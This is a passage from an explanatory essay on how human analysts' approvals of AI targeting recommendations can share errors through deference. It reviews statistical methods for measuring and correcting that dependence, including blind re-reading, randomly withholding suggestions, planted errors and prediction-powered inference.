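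Adding an independent analyst doesn't necessarily help, because the method may underestimate her accuracy when she disagrees with the others. If one of the three never defers and the other two still defer together, the method estimates that the deferential pair are 98.9% accurate and the independent analyst is 76.9% accurate. Their real accuracies are 80.8% and 88%, so a manager who used the estimates to choose the best analysts would dismiss the most accurate one.

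If each analyst defers to the machine independently of the others, the method's assumption holds, and the method would find the right answer with enough data. By a rough calculation, it would need about 50,000 recommendations, each reviewed by three analysts, because analysts would approve correct and incorrect recommendations at nearly the same rate.

Statistical checks on the same data do not reliably reveal correlated errors. With three analysts and a yes-or-no answer, the estimates in the table reproduce the observed votes exactly, so the checks cannot find a misfit. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which had correlated errors. Standard checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests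 as the correlated pair 50% to 65% of the time. The usual model also tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the correlated tests.

### Methods that allow for dependence

Newer methods drop the assumption of independence, but they need additional information to do so. Three analysts who each approve or reject a recommendation can produce eight voting patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's method already estimates seven quantities from them: how often the software is right, and two error rates for each analyst. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that adding terms for dependence can leave too little information in the data for a unique answer.

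Medical statisticians often fill the gap with a different kind of test. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give each patient a hidden trait, such as severe disease, that makes several tests more likely to be positive together. Test *j* detects the disease in patient *i* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼsᵢ*)),

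where *sᵢ* is the hidden trait and β*ⱼ* is how strongly it affects the test. When every β is zero, the tests are conditionally independent. In their simulations, four similar blood tests shared such a trait, while a fifth test, which grew the bacteria in a laboratory, did not. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so costs little precision. In targeting, a hidden trait could represent how strongly a picture tempts analysts to defer, and an inspection on the ground could take the place of the laboratory culture.

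Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to give the same answer. If these terms are the same whatever the truth is, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for the correlations. If the terms depend on the truth, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence. The analysts who defer together are an example of this, because two of their approvals should rank above three, and no vote that gives each approval a positive weight can rank them that way. In one of the paper's examples, a method that assumed independence chose the wrong answer with near-certainty, even though it had each judge's true error rates.

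Other methods look for a common influence in the votes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of an answer from influences that sway many judges at once, such as the answer's length. It reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks without using correct answers. One version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. Among approvals, the strongest shared influence may be deference, and the method could then count deference as quality. Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items that people have rated.

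In research on combining databases, *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that two sources that share many false values have probably copied, but shared true values may only mean that both sources are accurate. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this test becomes ineffective when the copied source is good. Analysts who copy very accurate software would be hard to catch for the same reason. The test also requires knowing which shared answers are false.

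The most common remedy is therefore a small set of trusted labels, though it doesn't make a large set of dependent labels independent. Hossain and colleagues used a trusted set to choose between majority voting and more elaborate rules. The procedure chose majority voting on all eight new datasets, so its main value was to prevent the use of an unsuitable rule. Once labels share errors, recombining them can help only a little. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

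It may be better to change the next reviewer's task. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, compare inspecting an existing label with obtaining a new one. In their model, a reviewer passes a right label with probability σ(*b* + *w*) and a wrong one with probability σ(*b* − *w*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), *w* is the reviewer's ability and *b* is the shared bias towards the label. With *w* = 1 and no bias, reviewers pass 73% of right labels and 27% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. With the same *w* and *b* = 3, they pass 98% and 88%, a ratio of 1.1. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that treats repeated inspections as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

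Their system instead tracks the chance that reviewers are agreeing because of a shared bias, and decides whether to inspect again, ask for a new label, refer the case to an arbitrator or stop. In simulations where bias made inspections unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and reviews by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the planning is optimal only if the system is given the strength of the biases in advance. Still, the lesson applies to targeting, where a third analyst usually helps more by labelling the image without the box than by inspecting a recommendation that two colleagues have approved, as long as the new label is less exposed to the bias than the inspection is.

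### Three kinds of label noise

Developers who train a model on approvals need to know how the wrong labels are distributed as well as how many there are. Label noise is random if every item has the same chance of a wrong label, as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. It is class-dependent if the chance depends only on the true answer, as when annotators mislabel 5% of tankers but only 1% of launchers. It is item-dependent if some tankers are more likely than others to be mislabelled. Approvals produce item-dependent noise because analysts who defer to the software approve its mistakes, which then become labels.

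Standard corrections can deal with random and class-dependent noise. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, adjust the loss, the penalty that a model tries to minimise during training. Let ρ₁ be the share of launchers mislabelled as something else, and ρ₀ the share of other vehicles mislabelled as launchers. If *L*(1) is the penalty when the label is "launcher" and *L*(0) the penalty when it is not, the corrected penalty for a vehicle labelled "launcher" is

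[(1 − ρ₀)*L*(1) − ρ₁*L*(0)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

The formula for the other label swaps the two classes. Averaged over the labelling errors, the corrected penalty equals the penalty the model would have received with true labels. For a group of similar vehicles of which a share *q* carry the label "launcher", the correction amounts to training the model as if the share were

(*q* − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

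In an example with approvals, a training set contains 400 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles. The software flagged all the launchers and 100 of the other vehicles, all of them tankers under camouflage nets. Analysts with a deference rate of 0.9 approved the flags on 396 launchers and 92 tankers, and the 1,900 unflagged vehicles are labelled correctly. The overall error rates are low, at 1% for launchers and 4.6% for other vehicles, but 92% of the netted tankers are labelled "launcher". Correcting that share with the overall error rates gives (0.92 − 0.046)/(1 − 0.046 − 0.01), or 93%, although the true share is zero.

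The correction fails because it spreads the errors evenly over all 2,000 vehicles, although the errors occur only on the tankers that the software already gets wrong. Adding more approvals would not help. A developer who knew that analysts approve 92% of netted tankers and 99% of netted launchers could put those rates into the formula, but the formula would then divide by their difference, 0.07. With 100 tankers, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 76 percentage points.

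### What a model learns from its own approved output

When an analyst approves a recommendation, the label she creates repeats the model's output. Training on it resembles self-training, a technique in which a model labels new data and is then trained on those labels. Self-training can help a model make better use of unlabelled data, but it provides no way to detect when a confident answer is wrong. Analysts are supposed to correct such errors, and they do so mainly by rejecting recommendations.

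A rejection can change a model much more than an approval can. In the usual training method for yes-or-no answers, each example shifts the log-odds of the model's score in proportion to the label minus the score. If the model gives a vehicle a score of 0.9, an approval (label 1) raises the log-odds by 0.1 units, while a rejection (label 0) lowers them by 0.9 units, nine times as much.

Suppose the software gives all of its 500 recommendations a score of 0.9, and 400 are right. Training on true labels would push the scores up by 400 × 0.1 = 40 units and down by 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they would fall towards 0.8, the share of recommendations that are right. Analysts with a deference rate of 0.9 approve 488 and reject 12. Training on their decisions pushes the scores up by 48.8 units and down by only 10.8, so they rise towards 0.976, the share approved. The model was already overconfident and becomes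 more so, and developers may take its higher scores as a sign that training has worked.

Only the 12 rejections differ from the model's own answers. Eight of them correct mistakes, out of 100 that the model made, and the other four teach it to reject real launchers. If developers repeat the cycle with each new version, the model that makes the next round's suggestions can learn errors that analysts approved in the previous round. The rejections would be the most valuable part of the file if the log separated those that meant "not a launcher" from the rest.

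If a developer trains on approved boxes and treats the rest of each image as background, the model also learns to treat the launchers that the software missed as background. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that omissions were the main labelling error in four widely used image datasets. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, missing objects equalled 44% of the original number of labels, while objects with the wrong class equalled 0.7%. Part of that gap reflects different rules about what to label, and most of the missing objects were small, but objects in satellite images are small too.

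Penquitt and colleagues also measured how much a suggested class influenced annotators. At least 11 people chose a class for each box after seeing a proposed one, and the researchers compared a small set of these answers with answers given without a proposal. Proposing a class clearly raised its share of the votes in Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, and among COCO's kitchen objects. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The KITTI result is encouraging for clear images of distinctive vehicles, but an image of a launcher under a net may be more like the cluttered kitchen images, where proposals did influence annotators.

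A statistical correction in *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) removed up to about half of the bias. The paper simulates annotators who accept a proposal with a certain probability, similar to the deference rate *d*. If a share *q* of annotators choose the proposal, the share who would have chosen it unprompted is (*q* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). This estimate is usable when *d* is small. With 11 annotators and *d* = 0.9, one person changing their mind would move it by 91 percentage points, and if all 11 deferred together, it would be meaningless.

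Correcting labels before training can improve the resulting model. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that biases caused by an event's rarity persisted after researchers combined several people's labels. Image-recognition networks trained on recalibrated labels were better at detecting rare events in new data, and their predicted probabilities were more accurate. But those biases did not come from a model's suggestions. Correcting for deference is harder, because Schroeder and colleagues found that reviewed labels moved towards the distribution of labels the model had proposed. Such labels would be unusually easy for the model being trained to fit, so a low training error would not show that the correction had worked.

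## Measuring how far approvals depend on the suggestion

The corrections for shared deference require knowing how often analysts approve wrong recommendations, which can't be determined from approval records alone. Estimating that rate requires hiding the suggestion in some reviews, inserting recommendations with known answers, or finding out what the targets really were.

### Blind re-reading of a random sample

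The simplest check is to draw a random sample of reviewed recommendations, remove the box, the label and the first analyst's decision, and ask a second analyst what the image shows. Statistics Sweden, whose verifiers had missed many errors in codes they could see, made this kind of check routine in 2011. Under the rule Svensson describes in *Coding of survey responses*, a second coder independently codes at least 5% of the manually coded records in each relevant survey, and if the two codes differ, a reconciliation step decides which is right. The share is often higher than 5% because the office wants enough records to measure every coder. When Svensson wrote, the office had not yet decided what error rate was unacceptable.

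Re-reading takes skilled people's time. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate that reviewing 5% of five types of radiology exam would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. According to Harris, the US National Center for Health Statistics cut the staff time spent measuring coding quality by 75% by using two blind coders instead of three and drawing smaller samples. But with the smaller samples, a batch with 10% errors had a 30% chance of passing, compared with almost none before.

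Blind re-reading can estimate deference even if nobody knows the truth. In the running example, analysts who see the box approve 97.6% of recommendations, while equally skilled colleagues who don't see it would call 76% of the same objects launchers. The deference rate is

*d* = (agreement with the suggestion visible − agreement with it hidden) / (1 − agreement with it hidden),

which here is (0.976 − 0.76)/0.24, or 0.9. If analysts defer more on some images than on others, the formula gives the rate among recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, which is where deference does its damage.

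*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and non-blind second readings of mammograms from 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. By the formula, seeing the decision removed about 15% of the objections. But screening centres chose for themselves whether to hide it, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blind. First readers have no earlier decision to see, so some of the difference probably came from the centres.

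The second analyst's answer has to be stored before the two analysts talk. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes 40 cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center that a second firearms examiner checked without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The two examiners differed in eight cases and settled all eight by discussion, so a file of only their final conclusions would show 40 agreements.

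### Withholding the suggestion at random

Random assignment removes the doubt about the screening centres. For each new recommendation, the software would randomly decide whether the analyst sees the label, and a tester would compare the two groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on real court decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge choosing whether to require cash bail received a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in randomly selected cases.

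The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of 943 cases when the recommendation was hidden and in 75.5% of 948 cases when it was visible. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendation. Seeing it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 32%.

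The design can also show whether the label increases mistakes when inspectors check every approved target but no rejected ones. In the running example, showing the label adds 72 launchers and 144 other vehicles to the approvals from every 1,000 recommendations. The lottery makes the number of real launchers about the same in both groups, so 72 more correct approvals mean 72 fewer launchers wrongly rejected. The visible label therefore causes 72 more mistakes per 1,000 recommendations, which is the 144 additional false approvals minus the 72 wrongful rejections avoided. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same reasoning to study bail decisions and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

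Withholding the suggestion adds little labour, but some analysts would have to decide about live targets without help that might be useful. A programme could limit the harm by showing the label after the analyst has answered and letting her reconsider. If the software hides the word "launcher" but still zooms in on the vehicle, the analyst knows that it found something there, so the suggestion is only partly withheld. Mixing in vehicles that the software did not flag would make the zoom less of a hint. An experienced user may also reproduce the software's errors from habit, as students did when they went on making a program's mistakes after its suggestions stopped. This would make the measured deference too low.

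### Recording a first answer before the reveal

A programme can delay the software's recommendation in every review instead of hiding it in some. The analyst records what she sees, the software then shows its recommendation, and she keeps or changes her answer. Holbrook and colleagues used this order in their drone experiments. The tester divides the number of switches to the software's answer by the number of first answers that contradicted it. If inspectors later learn the correct answers, the tester can also separate switches that corrected a mistake from switches that introduced one.

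For estimates on a scale, such as how many vehicles are in a depot, the equivalent measure is the weight of advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that its average is typically about 0.3, and that the average can hide very different behaviour. One analyst might move 30% of the way towards every suggestion, while another might ignore 70% of the suggestions and copy the rest. Both average 0.3, but only the second analyst's file still contains many independent estimates. A tester therefore needs the individual shifts as well as their average.

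Fogliato and colleagues report that the veterinary radiologists changed 70 provisional answers, 65 of them towards the model's answer. Answering before seeing the model's answer took those radiologists no extra time, but it could slow an analyst of satellite imagery considerably unless the software showed her where to look.

The main advantage of this method is that every review produces an answer that the current suggestion did not influence. A developer can use that first answer as a label while the commander relies on the final one. The switch rate is harder to generalize to ordinary work, because people become attached to an answer they have committed to. An analyst who rarely switches may still defer heavily when the software's suggestion is on the screen from the start. She may also learn to enter careless first answers because she knows the suggestion will follow. Comparing a sample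 of first answers with fully blind readings would show whether this is happening.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a recommendation that the tester knows is wrong, such as a "launcher" label on an archived picture of a vehicle that troops later found to be a tanker. The idea is at least as old as a 1959 paper by A. J. McKeon, cited by Harris, on estimating error rates "by means of controlled errors".

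Suppose analysts receive 200 planted wrong recommendations among their usual work and approve 184. Their false-approval rate is 184/200, or 92%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 95%. If they approve 99% of correct recommendations, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.92, or about 1.08. Treating the 99% as exact, the ratio is between about 1.04 and 1.13. If the software is right 80% of the time, between 80.6% and 81.9% of approved targets are real.

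Two hundred planted errors are therefore enough to show that a group's approvals are weak evidence, but too few to rank individual analysts. If ten analysts see 20 each, one who approves 18 could have a true approval rate from about 70% to 97%.

These figures apply to real mistakes only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. The same problem has long existed in airport security, where scanners project stored X-ray images of guns and bombs onto passengers' luggage, and many airports use the share that screeners catch to decide who needs retraining. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88%. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was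 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

Analysts can catch a planted targeting error just because it looks fake. If a third of the planted errors looked fake and analysts caught all of those, the test would measure a false-approval rate of 61% when the real rate was 92%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.08. Errors that the software made on past images should be more convincing than errors a tester invents, but the archive contains only the mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

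Reviewers also learn to look for tests. Staff at the Houston laboratory slipped 973 invented cases into its normal work between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. One test was given away by handwriting too neat for a police officer, and another by a gun that an examiner knew from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each correct guess, charges them a dollar for each wrong one, and uses their reasons to make later tests more realistic. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The testers can also make mistakes. One analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a planted cocaine sample because the staff who prepared it had contaminated it.

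People may check more carefully when they know they may be tested, which is why *Blind testing in firearms* warns that openly declared tests may overstate accuracy. Planting errors also makes errors more common. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, which is partly why airports plant fake ones. So a false-approval rate measured in a month with planted errors may be too low for approvals that analysts gave the year before, when nobody was testing them.

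In live targeting, a planted error could get people killed if it escaped the test. The Houston laboratory registers its test fingerprints only in a local database, under false names, and informs the police officer named on a test request. Targeting software would need to block planted targets from reaching anyone who chooses or strikes targets. Even with a perfect block, a planted launcher could draw attention from a real one, and an analyst could dismiss a real launcher as a test. Replaying archived images in a separate queue avoids both dangers, but analysts who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently. That loss of realism seems well worth accepting for a first measurement.

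### Testing whether approvals add anything to the model

If the truth about enough targets is known, a tester can ask directly whether the analysts' decisions contain information that the model lacked. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this into a statistical test. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Ŷ* the human judgement and *X* everything the model had to go on. If the human adds nothing, *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent once *X* is known. The test works as follows:

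1. Pair up cases that look identical, or nearly so, to the model.
2. In each pair, swap the two human decisions with a probability of one half, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this many times. If random swapping hardly ever produces as few errors as the real decisions, the human was using something outside *X*.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine facts about the patient. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, so the doctors were clearly using information that the score left out. But their decisions were right only 55% of the time, because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need it. A simple cut-off on the score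 could reach 79%, which shows that a judge can add information and still be less accurate than the model.

For targeting, *X* could be the model's confidence score. The test would then check whether approved recommendations are real more often than rejected ones with the same score. The result could be positive even if each approval carried little information. Suppose 1,000 recommendations have the same score and analysts defer in 90% of reviews. Pairing the recommendations at random gives 500 pairs, of which about 13 would get worse after a swap and one or two would get better. That is strong evidence that the analysts add something, but nearly all of the information is in their 24 rejections, and each approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08.

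The test shows whether the approvals carry information, but not how much each one carries. Alur and colleagues also warn that their procedure works poorly when *X* has many dimensions, as an image does, and that it does not account for decisions that change the outcome, as a strike can.

### Correcting many approvals with a few trusted labels

A small random sample with trustworthy labels can correct an estimate from a large file of approvals. Auditors call a version of this double checking. In *Double Checking for Two Error Types*, one auditor checks a large sample, a second re-checks part of it, and a formula combines the two to estimate the error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the same logic, long familiar in survey sampling, to predictions from machine-learning models. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction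 over the large set and subtract the average error found in the small one:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*).

Here *f* is the easily obtained answer, *Y* is the trusted answer, *N* is the number of cases with only the easily obtained answer, and *n* is the number with both.

Approvals can take the place of *f*. Suppose analysts have approved 97.6% of 10,000 recommendations, and inspectors check another 500, chosen at random, against the truth. Analysts had approved 488 of the 500, or 97.6%, but only 400, or 80%, were right. The approval rate in this sample therefore overstates the software's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 97.6% approval rate for the 10,000 gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. Analysts also approved 92 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the sample, a false-approval rate of 92%. The interval for that rate, 85% to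 96%, is wider than with 200 planted errors, but it is based on mistakes the software actually made.

The correction removes the bias whatever the quality of the approvals, but the large file is useful only if the approvals carry information. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) refines the correction by weighting the predictions, here the approvals, by how well they track the truth. With that weighting, 10,000 approvals would add as much precision as inspecting about 350 more targets if the analysts never deferred, but only about 16 more if they deferred in 90% of reviews. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows more generally that uninformative predictions leave the required number of trusted labels unchanged.

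In one encouraging example, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared, using a model's reading of satellite images and labels that came largely from field visits. They needed 21 trusted labels to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the model.

The small sample has to be random, because inspecting only the targets that analysts argued about would give the wrong correction for the rest. The analysts also mustn't know which cases inspectors will check, or they may be more careful with those.

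### Why review times and override rates are weak substitutes

Software can easily log how long each review took and how often analysts overruled the machine. A very short review time can rule out a proper check, but a longer one shows little, since the emissions workers spent as long on wrong answers as on right ones. The veterinary radiologists' average times per image ranged from about one minute to more than six, and Fogliato and colleagues discarded times above 15 minutes, assuming the radiologist had taken a break.

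*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of generative models in software security, argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing its output. But a nonzero override rate doesn't show that the operator is reviewing it. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, an analyst could match that rate by rejecting a fifth of its recommendations at random, and about four fifths of the vehicles she rejected would be real launchers.

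A study of real court decisions, reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), found that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations while others did worse. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct before trial. Counting how often judges overrode the algorithm would not distinguish the two groups. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining override rates with reviews of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements.

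### When nobody learns what the target was

Many of these calculations assume that someone eventually confirms what each target was. In war, that may be impossible because the vehicle drives away, a strike destroys it, or troops cannot reach the area. The targets that troops do inspect are unlikely to be a random sample, since they tend to be in places that friendly forces have reached. The methods differ in how much they can show without this confirmation.

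| Method | Without the truth about real targets | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-reading | How often a fresh reading supports the approval | Error rates of both readings |
| Random withholding | How much the suggestion raises agreement | Whether the suggestion improves decisions |
| First answer, then reveal | How often analysts switch to the software's answer | How many switches corrected a mistake |
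| Planted errors | False-approval rate on the planted items | Whether real errors are equally hard to spot |
| Test for added information | Nothing | Whether approvals add to the model's score |

Blind readings are not accurate enough to treat as the truth. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* assumes that the second auditor never errs, but blind analysts err often. If blind readings replaced the inspections in the running example, the corrected estimate of the software's accuracy would settle at 76%, when the real figure is 80%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 76% but would not remove the bias.

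Shared evidence can instead make the software look more accurate than it is. If 100 of 500 recommendations are wrong and camouflage nets fool everyone in 50 of those, blind analysts who made no other mistakes would put the software's accuracy at 90% rather than the true 80%. Some of the re-readings should therefore use a different sensor or a later image.

Sometimes even experts can't determine the correct label. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a panel of radiologists to label 50 medical images independently of the labels in a public collection. The panel graded 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. Measured against the public labels, AI assistance appeared to raise annotators' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, but a gain of that size is hard to interpret when experts consider nearly half of the images indeterminate.

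Blind analysts should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell". If they call 380 of 500 objects launchers, 70 something else and 50 undecidable, the share they would count as launchers is between 76% and 86%, depending on how they would classify the 50 undecided objects if they had to choose. Forcing them to choose would give a single figure that hides this uncertainty.

### What to record with each label

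A developer who receives an approval years later can weigh it only if the file shows how the analyst reached it.

| What to record | What a later user can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Whether the location, class and score were visible, and from when | Whether the suggestion could have influenced the answer |
| Any first answer, including "cannot tell" | A label that preceded the suggestion |
| The sources the analyst opened, with their dates and origins | Whether she had evidence that the model lacked |
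| The time of each step | Whether she answered before the reveal, and opened a source before deciding |
| The object she named, and her reason for approving or rejecting | Whether a rejection meant "not a launcher" or something else |

Suppose an entry shows that an analyst saw only the location at 09:14, wrote "probably a tanker" at 09:15, saw the machine's label, "launcher," at 09:16 and approved it eight seconds later without opening anything else. A developer should keep "probably a tanker" as the label and count the approval as a switch. If she had instead opened new thermal footage at 09:17 and approved at 09:22, the approval might well be the better label. If the log recorded only "approved," the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

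England's breast screening database already includes one of these fields, which records whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision when saving an opinion. Cooper and colleagues used it to compare blind and non-blind readings across more than a million women. A reader marked as blind could still have looked up the first decision in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think this was rare. A targeting log would have a similar gap if analysts could hear about a recommendation in a chat message or from a colleague.

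Nobody can add these details to old approvals. If the file doesn't show whether the suggestion was visible, a developer should assume it was and pay for blind readings of a random sample before using the rest.
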